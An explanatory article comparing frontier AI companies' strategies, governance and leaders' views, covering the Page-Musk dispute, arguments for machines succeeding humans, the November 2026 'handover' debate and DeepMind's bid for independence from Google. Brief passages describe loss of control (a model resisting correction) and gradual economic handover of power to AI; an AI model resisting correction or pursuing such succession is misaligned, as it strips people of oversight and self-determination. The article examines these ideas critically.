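# How Google, Musk's companies and their rivals differ in their approach to advanced AI

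## The companies and the choices that divide them

A small group of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, builds the world's most capable artificial intelligence. They recruit from the same pool of researchers and compete on the same tests, but they differ in who controls them, how they earn money and how dangerous their leaders believe the technology to be. The longest-running dispute over these differences is between Google, under its co-founder Larry Page, and Elon Musk. Musk helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI, and both times he saw Google as a rival.

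These companies all build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, read a contract and answer a question about physics. The term is relative, so a model is no longer at the frontier once better ones arrive. Companies also use the term in marketing. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls the larger model "our new frontier model for your hardest projects".

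Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is scarce enough that rivals rent it from one another. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for compute from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Neither term has an agreed test, so each company has some room to decide when it has reached either one.

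Misuse and loss of control are two dangers that recur in the arguments. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a gang has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. The two dangers need different remedies. Vetting customers helps against misuse but does very little about a model that resists correction inside the company that made it.

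An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Publishing the weights spreads the technology beyond a few firms, but the developer cannot recall a copy, and anyone who has one can try to remove its safeguards.

### Who leads in late 2026

El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio de la inteligencia* (2026) counted 13 firms that mattered in June: six American, six Chinese and one European. Their order changes quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In July, its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed the six labs that scored above 50 on an earlier version of the index, and Google was not among them. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a harder version with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6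 Astra scored 57 and Google's best model 50.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the next day and took first place with 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. It held first place for less than two weeks before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came in second on 17 November. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its most expensive effort level and ties at 62 one level down.

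Other tests rank the companies differently. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the last week of November, followed by Meta and Anthropic, and the best Chinese model was 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which tests simulated office work, puts Anthropic, Meta and the Beijing company Moonshot AI within ten points of one another, well inside the margin of error. OpenAI, which created the tasks for that test, has no model in the top fifteen.

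Which company leads depends on the test and the week, and leads have become shorter. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped Epoch's capability index for roughly a year from March 2023, and that no later model has stayed on top for much more than three months.

The gap between countries has lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its Intelligence Index to private questions, the open-weight models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Public tests may have inflated their earlier scores, though the new tests are also harder.

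As of early December 2026 the main companies stand as follows.

| Company | Models | Who leads or controls it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (parent: Alphabet) | Gemini | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most votes; Sundar Pichai is chief executive | First in Arena's user vote |
| OpenAI | GPT | Sam Altman; a nonprofit foundation controls the company | Second on the Intelligence Index |
| Anthropic | Claude | Dario Amodei; a public benefit corporation | First on the Intelligence Index |
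| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Elon Musk holds most votes | Behind the leaders |
| Meta | Muse | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | Near the top in user votes and office work |
| Microsoft | MAI | Satya Nadella; publicly traded | Outside the top places; large cloud seller |
| Amazon | Nova | Andy Jassy; publicly traded | Outside the top places; large cloud seller |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Eddie Wu; publicly traded | Seventh on office work |
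| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Yang Zhilin, founder; private | Best Chinese score on the Intelligence Index |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder; private | Among the best with weights already public in October |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's operating company is also one. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The old name remains in common use. The assessment of the company's standing comes from Musk himself, who was asked in November how the forthcoming Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5 and answered "Not as good". *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, from International Business Times UK, reports both that answer and his forecast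 that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

### Four choices

Four choices distinguish the companies' strategies better than test scores do. The first is what their leaders think the danger is. A chief executive who mainly fears misuse will restrict who gets the model, while one who fears loss of control has a reason to slow down the research itself. One who fears that a single rival will end up with all the power has a reason to build faster. Some leaders think the danger is overstated and so see most precautions as wasteful.

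Super-voting shares carry extra votes, which let founders control a company and overrule other shareholders without owning most of it. Page and Brin have 52% of Alphabet's votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal to end the arrangement. Alphabet (2026) nominated both men to its board again this year.

Musk's control is tighter. He had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its shares began trading in June, and has had about 82% since, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?*. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that listing, that he can elect the entire board. Only holders of one class of shares can dismiss him, and he controls that class. Overseers of several investment funds therefore complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself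 for him to be dismissed.

Control inside the company matters as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, faults OpenAI for letting its leadership override its safety advisory group. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could stop a release over executives' objections.

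The choice outsiders can see most easily is how each company funds its AI work. Google relies mainly on advertising. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of the group's revenue in 2025, while the group's AI segment lost $6.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, discusses Google's DeepMind and says that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without the best model.

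Finally, companies differ in the safeguards they accept before release. Testing ranges from in-house checks to evaluation by outsiders with real access, and sales range from open to limited to vetted customers. OpenAI sells its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security firms, and Anthropic requires verification for Claude Mythos 5.2. The most demanding safeguard is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated protections are not in place.

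### A two-month delay

A made-up case shows how the choices interact. Two firms own the same model. One gives it away and sells advertising beside the answers; the other sells it to banks and hospitals. Late testing turns up a flaw with a 10% chance of causing a serious public failure. Two more months of work would cut that to 2%. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will wait if

(reduction in the chance of failure) × (what a failure would cost the firm) > (what the delay would cost the firm).

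Suppose a failure would cost the advertising firm $1 billion in lost users and bad press. Waiting saves it 8% of that, or $80 million, but two months without the new model cost it $200 million, because its users pay nothing and can switch to another app the same afternoon. It therefore releases the model. A failure would cost the other firm $5 billion, because regulators would scrutinize its customers and the customers would cancel. This firm waits, which saves it $400 million and costs it only $150 million, since banks sign annual contracts and take months to approve a new model anyway.

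The usual argument that business customers make a company careful depends on how much a delay would cost. If people will keep using the advertising firm's search engine whatever model sits behind it, a delay might cost the firm $50 million, and it would wait. The business seller could lose $500 million by delaying while its largest customers are choosing suppliers and a rival has just launched something better, so it would release its model.

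If a company delays a model, a rival could realistically launch one first. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Had it waited two months, Google and OpenAI would both have released newer models first.

Neither firm's calculation includes harm to people who aren't customers of either firm. If the flaw would also do $20 billion of damage to these people, waiting is worth another $1.6 billion to the world, but nothing extra to either firm unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the damage.

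The remaining choices also affect whether the model is released. The 10% is an estimate, and a leader who thinks the danger is overblown will put it at 1%. If the safety team disagrees, the outcome depends on whether anyone can overrule that leader. A company that has bound itself in advance not to release a model with such a flaw is not supposed to make this calculation at all.

### What companies say and what they do

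A company's stated strategy is what it or its leaders say they intend, and why. Its revealed strategy is what an observer would infer from decisions that required the company to give something up, such as delaying a launch or refusing a contract. The two can come to differ even if nobody lies.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) sets this decision beside Altman's earlier remark that combining advertising and AI was "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI said that advertising helps fund access for people who cannot or will not pay. That may well be true, but the company still chose advertising once free users became expensive.

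In September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Altman endorsed his call for independent evaluators, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Launches had resumed by the first week of October, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which raised the top score on the Intelligence Index, within about two months of its chief executive's essay.

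This doesn't prove bad faith. Amodei asked for coordination between companies and countries, and a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first. But judging by their actions so far, all four companies' strategy is to keep pace with their rivals.

Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon, Nolan reports, and the Pentagon then told the military to stop using its products. A principle that a company keeps despite losing military business deserves more weight than one that has never been tested. But Anthropic has also weakened its pledge to pause, as have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute.

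A company's conduct can also be misleading. By August, Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engineers at DeepMind told Nolan that the company had neglected coding, though outsiders might have taken the delays for caution.

The quality of this evidence varies. Witnesses in court testify under oath and face cross-examination, but they answer the questions that the litigants' lawyers choose to ask. Securities filings are good evidence on votes and losses because companies risk legal liability for false statements in them, but they contain little about what anyone believes about superintelligence. Company policies state promises precisely, but companies can rewrite them. Google, for example, removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

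Outside ratings score every firm on the same scale, but they depend partly on what each firm chooses to disclose. Only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index returned its survey. Journalists interview people who are not quoted in any filing, often without naming them. Nolan's account of DeepMind draws on three current employees and one former employee, and a Google spokesperson disputed parts of it.

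There is further reason to be skeptical of what competitors say about each other. Musk competes with Google and OpenAI and has sued OpenAI, so he has an interest in how both are seen. Anthropic's founders have a similar interest when they explain why they left OpenAI.

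## Larry Page's case for building advanced AI inside Google

Larry Page already wanted Google to build artificial intelligence in October 2000, when the company was two years old and, by his account, earned about $80 million a year from search advertising. He told an interviewer that month that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares this remark with the company's present models. Page reasoned that a perfect search engine would have to understand everything on the web and what each user wanted, and that anything able to do both would be intelligent, but he said Google was nowhere near it.

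In May 2002, Larry Page told an audience at Stanford that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if fully solving it would require human-level AI. So Page already thought that Google needed human-level AI to finish its ordinary job of organizing the world's information.

In a talk quoted in O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*, a collection of the founders' remarks, Page predicted that AI would need a lot of computation and not many clever algorithms. His evidence was that human DNA comes to about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than Windows or Linux. If the instructions for a person are that short, he argued, the program behind human thought probably isn't very complicated.

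This argument has a gap, because a short program can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, and a baby needs years of experience before its 600 megabytes produce anything clever. But Page's practical conclusion has held up well, because much of the progress in AI since then has come from more compute. If compute is the main ingredient, the company with the most computers has the best chance of building advanced AI, so Page's theory was also a reason for Google to be the one to build it.

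### The purchase of DeepMind

Google began paying high prices for AI researchers in 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students showed that a neural network could recognize common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million, and they held an auction. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the industry (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that Microsoft dropped out twice and that Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while offers were still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google.

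DeepMind, a London start-up, had also bid but quickly gave up. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded it in 2010 to build AGI, with about $2.25 million from the investor Peter Thiel and his firm. Hassabis had promised his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Once the largest companies were competing for researchers, he concluded he had to sell.

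Page had seen a DeepMind system learn to play old Atari games and wanted to buy the company. The writer Sebastian Mallaby reports that Page argued his case to Hassabis at a party in 2013, and that Google's finance chief compared AI with atomic energy. Facebook was also bidding. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept their conditions on military use and independent oversight. Google accepted the conditions and bought DeepMind in January 2014.

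Metz and colleagues put Google's offer for DeepMind at $650 million, while *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), which is based on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives $500 million. Either figure was high for a laboratory known mainly for a program that played Breakout. But within about two years, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which most researchers had thought was ten years away.

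Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to prevent the sale. According to Isaacson's book, he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

### A rich and patient owner

Page explained his general approach in an interview with Helft (2014), *Larry Page explains why dominant tech companies falter*. He said that big technology companies decline because they keep doing the same thing on a slightly larger scale until ambitious people no longer want to work there. Google's answer was to make large bets in areas that looked unrelated to search. People inside the company had once complained that Gmail was unrelated to search. Page also thought that the world spent far too little on important technology, and he gave self-driving cars and search as examples.

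For AI, the argument is that Google can fund long, risky research more easily than a start-up can. A laboratory might cost $300 million a year for ten years and then have a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $60 billion. Ignoring interest, it would cost $3 billion and return $6 billion on average, so it would be a good investment, but nine times out of ten the money would be lost. A start-up would have to persuade new investors every couple of years that its laboratory was making progress, and the easiest way to do that is to sell something early, even if it distracts from the research. Google doesn't have this problem. Its search advertising brought in just under $200 billion in 2024, so the laboratory's annual cost would be less than one day of that revenue.

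Shareholders can demand that even a rich company stop spending on projects with no product. At most companies, an impatient fund can buy a stake, win over other investors and replace the directors. Page and Sergey Brin's super-voting shares prevent that at Google, so the two founders can keep funding a laboratory through ten bad years.

A defender of Page could also argue that building advanced AI inside Google is safer. An owner who doesn't need revenue from AI can leave a dangerous system unreleased, and if most of the best researchers work in one place, there is nobody to race against. Musk has said that Google and DeepMind once had about three-quarters of all AI talent. He meant it as a warning, but someone worried about a race between companies might have found it reassuring.

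The safety case seems weaker to me than the financial one, because patience about money is not the same as caution about danger.

Page was willing to wait for AI because he wanted it badly, and nothing in his public remarks suggests he wanted it to arrive later. The super-voting shares protect the founders' judgement, good or bad, so they block an investor who wants more caution as well as one who wants quicker profits. The arrangement also depends on the founders staying interested, and Page gave up executive leadership in 2019 (Gulf News, *Larry Page's space prediction wins Elon Musk's praise*, 2026). Google also could not keep AI development to itself. In 2015 the newly founded OpenAI hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading researchers, for $1.9 million a year plus a bonus.

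### The argument with Musk

Page and Musk had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often slept at Page's house. In 2014 Page said publicly that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity". They later fell out over AI, and most of what is known about the break comes from Musk.

Metz and colleagues, who give the most detailed account, place the argument in July 2015, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in Napa Valley. After dinner on the first night, Page and Musk sat by a fire pit, and some of the thirty-odd guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans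 over the digital life-forms of the future.

Isaacson's biography, as Thier summarizes it, says the two men argued at a birthday party in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans. An argument that year would have come before Google bought DeepMind and would explain why Musk tried to stop the sale, while one in 2015 would have come after the sale and only weeks before the dinner that led to OpenAI. Both dates could be right, since Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions* says Musk described several arguments to Isaacson.

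Musk has described his conversation with Page at least three times. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page wanted a "digital god", and that there were witnesses when Page called him a speciesist, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* (2023). "Digital god" is Musk's summary, not a quotation from Page. In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the conversation took place in 2015. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", he said, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In December 2026 he told the magazine Tablet that he had insisted on a future that included humans, not only machine consciousness, and had responded to being called a speciesist by asking which team Page was on. Huxiu, a Chinese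 business site, published a translation.

Musk gave the 2026 testimony under oath, but he was also seeking more than $150 billion in damages. His accusation that OpenAI betrayed a mission to benefit humanity is stronger if he founded the company to protect humanity from Google. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented it. Musk's own explanations also vary. He told Isaacson that Page stopped seeing him because he had recruited Sutskever, a more ordinary business dispute.

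The insult has better support. The physicist Max Tegmark described the dispute in his book *Life 3.0*, published in 2017, years before the lawsuit. According to a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Tegmark wrote that Page accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. Tegmark is not neutral, as he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Musk helped to fund. Metz and colleagues also interviewed two of the party guests but don't say which details came from them. Musk is the only source for the "digital god", for his own replies, and for the claim that Page did not care whether humanity survived.

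Semana's *Elon Musk reaccionó a una predicción de Larry Page sobre el futuro* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor of Google, recalled Page making similar remarks at a lunch at SpaceX in 2015. According to Suleyman, Page questioned his attitude to other forms of intelligence and said that by the end of the century Page himself would be exploring the galaxies at the head of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself. The story confirms that Page took digital life seriously, but he evidently expected to be there himself, which sounds more like merging with machines than being replaced by them.

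None of these accounts includes a reply from Page. The closest is a comment from 2014, when he called Musk's plan to back up humanity a worthy goal. That comment is hard to reconcile with indifference to human survival.

### Whether machines should succeed people

Page has not published an argument for letting machines succeed humans. The remarks that others attribute to him suggest something like this:

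1. A being matters morally because of its mind, meaning what it can feel, want and understand, and not because of its material.
2. Machines will eventually have minds at least as rich as ours.
3. Machines can live in places where people cannot, such as between the stars, so there could be far more of them.
4. A future with more and richer minds is better than one with fewer.
5. A future that belongs to machines would therefore be better than one that belongs to people, and to prefer the human one is speciesism.

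Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the term famous, uses it mainly about animals. *“Moral Philosopher” Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2026), a hostile commentary in Science and Culture Today, quotes his complaint that AI models offer recipes for pigs and chickens but not for cats and dogs, although all of them can suffer. Singer's objection depends on the animals being sentient (able to feel), so it does not apply to a machine that feels nothing, which has no interests to neglect however intelligent it is.

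Even if machines do feel, Singer's principle only requires people to count machines' interests equally, not to make way for them. Someone can think a pig's pain matters as much as a person's without thinking people should give up their land to pigs. Equal consideration also protects the people already alive, whose interests still matter just as much when something more intelligent exists.

The value of a machine future depends largely on whether the machines would be conscious. If they aren't, a galaxy full of them could contain brilliant engineering and nobody to enjoy it. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and intelligence doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious. Suppose a machine future would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machines are conscious, and nothing if they aren't. Someone who gives consciousness a 20% chance would then value the machine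 future at twice the human one on average, and would choose it despite an 80% chance of leaving a universe in which nobody feels anything. Waiting looks much better than either choice, because people who wait can still change their minds once they know more.

Consciousness wouldn't be enough either, since conscious machines could be miserable or care about nothing that people value. The competition that Page reportedly described makes this problem worse. If many kinds of intelligence fight over resources, the kind that is best at getting them will win, and there is no reason to expect that kind to have the best lives as well.

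The argument also leaves out consent. Even if the machine future would be better overall, it wouldn't follow that a company may bring it about, just as a family may not move into someone else's house because they would enjoy it more than the owners do. Billions of people have plans, children and political rights that depend on humans staying in charge, and none of them voted for Google's directors. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026) therefore argues that voters and their representatives should take these decisions away from the companies.

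Consenting to something permanent is difficult even when people are asked. In a New York Times essay republished by the Bulgarian site Taralej, Ezra Klein imagines a button that would make China vastly superior to the United States while making Americans richer and healthier than ever. He doubts the comfort would be worth it, because nobody could regain control. People who pressed the button would also be choosing for everyone born later.

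Defenders of succession can reply that every generation gives way to another with different values, that most parents are glad of it, and that digital descendants should be no different. One answer is that children take over without pushing their parents aside. They grow up among their parents and depend on them for years, and the parents keep their rights in old age. A slow, voluntary merger with machines would meet much of this objection, unlike a competition that the best wins. Metz and colleagues attribute both ideas to Page.

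Musk's position has moved closer to this than his story about the party suggests. He testified that his brain-chip company Neuralink aims for "AI-human symbiosis", which is also a kind of merger. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. thezvi (2026) concluded in a critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk would accept the loss of humans as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk told Tablet in December that he is still on humanity's side and that people should remain as a safeguard, but in October he had written that Page might be right about the probes.

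### The quarrel of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand to superintelligent AI, a milder version of the same question. On 22 November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for their control over the future was a terrible sales pitch.

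Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, said these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even wrong. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei as saying in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. An old Anthropic slide that emerged in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

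Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He said that letting AI govern, like autocracy, is a terrible idea because people should not give up self-determination even to get better decisions. Letting AI drive a car or design a drug is a different matter, and his view on that is mixed. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios told Castro (2026) that it stood by its report (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

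Everyone involved had a commercial motive. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and its rivals had reason to make it look extreme. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements and suspected that the "top AI executives" in the story were mostly from OpenAI. The slide is harder to dismiss, but it shows only what someone at Anthropic once wrote, which may not be what Amodei believes now.

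OpenAI believes there should be limits on how far AI exceeds people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, but that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Like Anthropic, OpenAI rejects rule by AI and wants some limits, but continues to build more capable systems.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but competition could erode it. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term futures, explains how in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his personal views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to let the AI run it. If that happens throughout the economy, people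 lose control of the economy even though nobody decided to put AI in charge. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball adds that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could remove that need.

Ball answers with what he calls "human chauvinism", the view that people are entitled to go on running civilization because they built it. Page reportedly used this idea as an insult, but Ball openly defends it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that he never explains what makes human rule good, and that his proposals could leave a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly. The second objection is more damaging, since human control is much less valuable to most people if only a handful of executives hold it.

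thezvi argues that no company has a stable alternative to a handover, and that the only one he knows of which isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence at all. The difficulty is already visible in AI research itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say how much supervision is enough. In September, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

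## DeepMind's attempts to place an outside check on Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to bar military use of the laboratory's technology and to set up a board to oversee ethics and safety. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, then spent about seven years trying to give people outside Google a real say over how the company used their work. They ended up with a review council made up mostly of Google executives.

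The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, which the magazine Colossus excerpted. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to over a hundred people, including Suleyman. A reviewer in The Wire praises the research but says that Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis sometimes becomes advocacy, and that Suleyman tells a very different story about his departure. The sums discussed in the negotiations come from Mallaby's book.

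### The agreement behind the sale

The public learned of the ethics board and the sale at the same time. In *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, Efrati (2014) cited two people familiar with the deal who said the board was meant to make sure nobody abused the technology.

Five years later, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described a contract backing the promise. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that both companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

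If Hodson's source is right, DeepMind had more than a verbal promise. But the agreement covered AGI, for which there is no accepted test. Google could presumably do as it liked with a system that wrote software or read medical scans, unless someone established that it was AGI.

The agreement would also have been difficult to enforce. British company law generally lets a majority shareholder remove a company's directors by a simple vote, and the directors decide whether the company goes to court. Google owned all of DeepMind, so if DeepMind had sued over a breach, Google could have replaced the directors who brought the case. To get around this, the founders or the board's outside members would have needed a right to sue in their own names, and Hodson doesn't mention one.

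The founders evidently didn't think the agreement was enough either, since they kept negotiating for something stronger.

### One meeting at SpaceX

According to Mallaby, the board met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015. The guests included Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Bringing in Musk fitted Hassabis's belief at the time that AGI would be safest if a single group of elite scientists built it, with no rivals to race against.

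Four months later Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new competitor. Mallaby, giving Hassabis's side of the story, writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis. Musk had opposed Google's purchase of DeepMind from the start, so a seat on a safety board was unlikely to satisfy him. Suleyman remembers Page talking about von Neumann probes over lunch at SpaceX, also in 2015, and this may have been the same day. If so, the board's only meeting brought together an owner, Page, and an overseer, Musk, who disagreed about whether humans needed to stay in charge.

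Almost any board would have had a similar problem in 2015. Few people understood AGI well enough to oversee it, and those who cared most about it were likely to want their own laboratory. Someone with less expertise would have been less likely to start a rival, but would have depended on DeepMind and Google to explain what they were building.

In 2019, Hodson's source still described the Ethics Board as solid legal protection. If it was the same board, the body with the right to control AGI had not met for more than three years.

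### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become part of a new holding company, Alphabet. Page would run Alphabet and Sundar Pichai would run Google. Because Alphabet would hold separate businesses, it was easier to imagine DeepMind as its own company alongside Google. DeepMind's campaign for independence became known as Project Mario.

One proposal was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Winning a disputed vote would have taken five votes, so either company would have needed the support of two independents. The board's value would therefore have depended on who chose them. If Alphabet had picked two, it would have had five votes it could rely on, enough to outvote the other four members.

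In 2017 DeepMind's founders planned to leave Google with $5 billion from outside investors. Hoffman offered $1 billion, although he was one of the guests whom Hassabis blamed for the SpaceX affair. But Google owned DeepMind, and no investor could buy it without Google's consent. The founders could instead resign, start again without their code and hope that their researchers followed. Many might have, because Hodson found that employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. But the founders also had a financial reason to stay. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payout from the sale.

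The money might not have lasted long either. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. If losses had kept growing at that rate, about 30% a year, $5 billion raised at the start of 2018 would have run out in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a much more expensive race. DeepMind would have been looking for new investors when they could ask for the most in return. It might also have lost the £54 million a year that Alphabet's companies were paying it for services.

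The founders also proposed turning DeepMind into a "global interest company", which, as the name suggests, would serve the world and not only its owner. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits. They reasoned that no single company should control AI this powerful, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Many British nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which normally have no shares, so nobody can buy control of them.

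By 2018 there was a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main terms, that would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind's research while giving it much more independence from Google. Term sheets usually aren't binding, and this one never became a final agreement.

On a video call in April 2021, Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. In a statement, DeepMind described the negotiations as a search for the best structure within Alphabet and said it still had "operational autonomy".

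### Why Google refused

Page favoured spinning DeepMind out, which fits his belief in large bets outside the main business. But he left the decision to Pichai, whose company would have lost the laboratory. Page and Sergey Brin could together have used their super-voting shares to insist on a spin-out, but Page chose not to use his power.

Pichai believed, with good reason, that AI was central to search and to Google's cloud business. An independent DeepMind could have sold its best work to Microsoft, or withheld it from Google on safety grounds while competitors released something similar. Google's managers would then have been responsible for the success of products whose most important component they didn't control.

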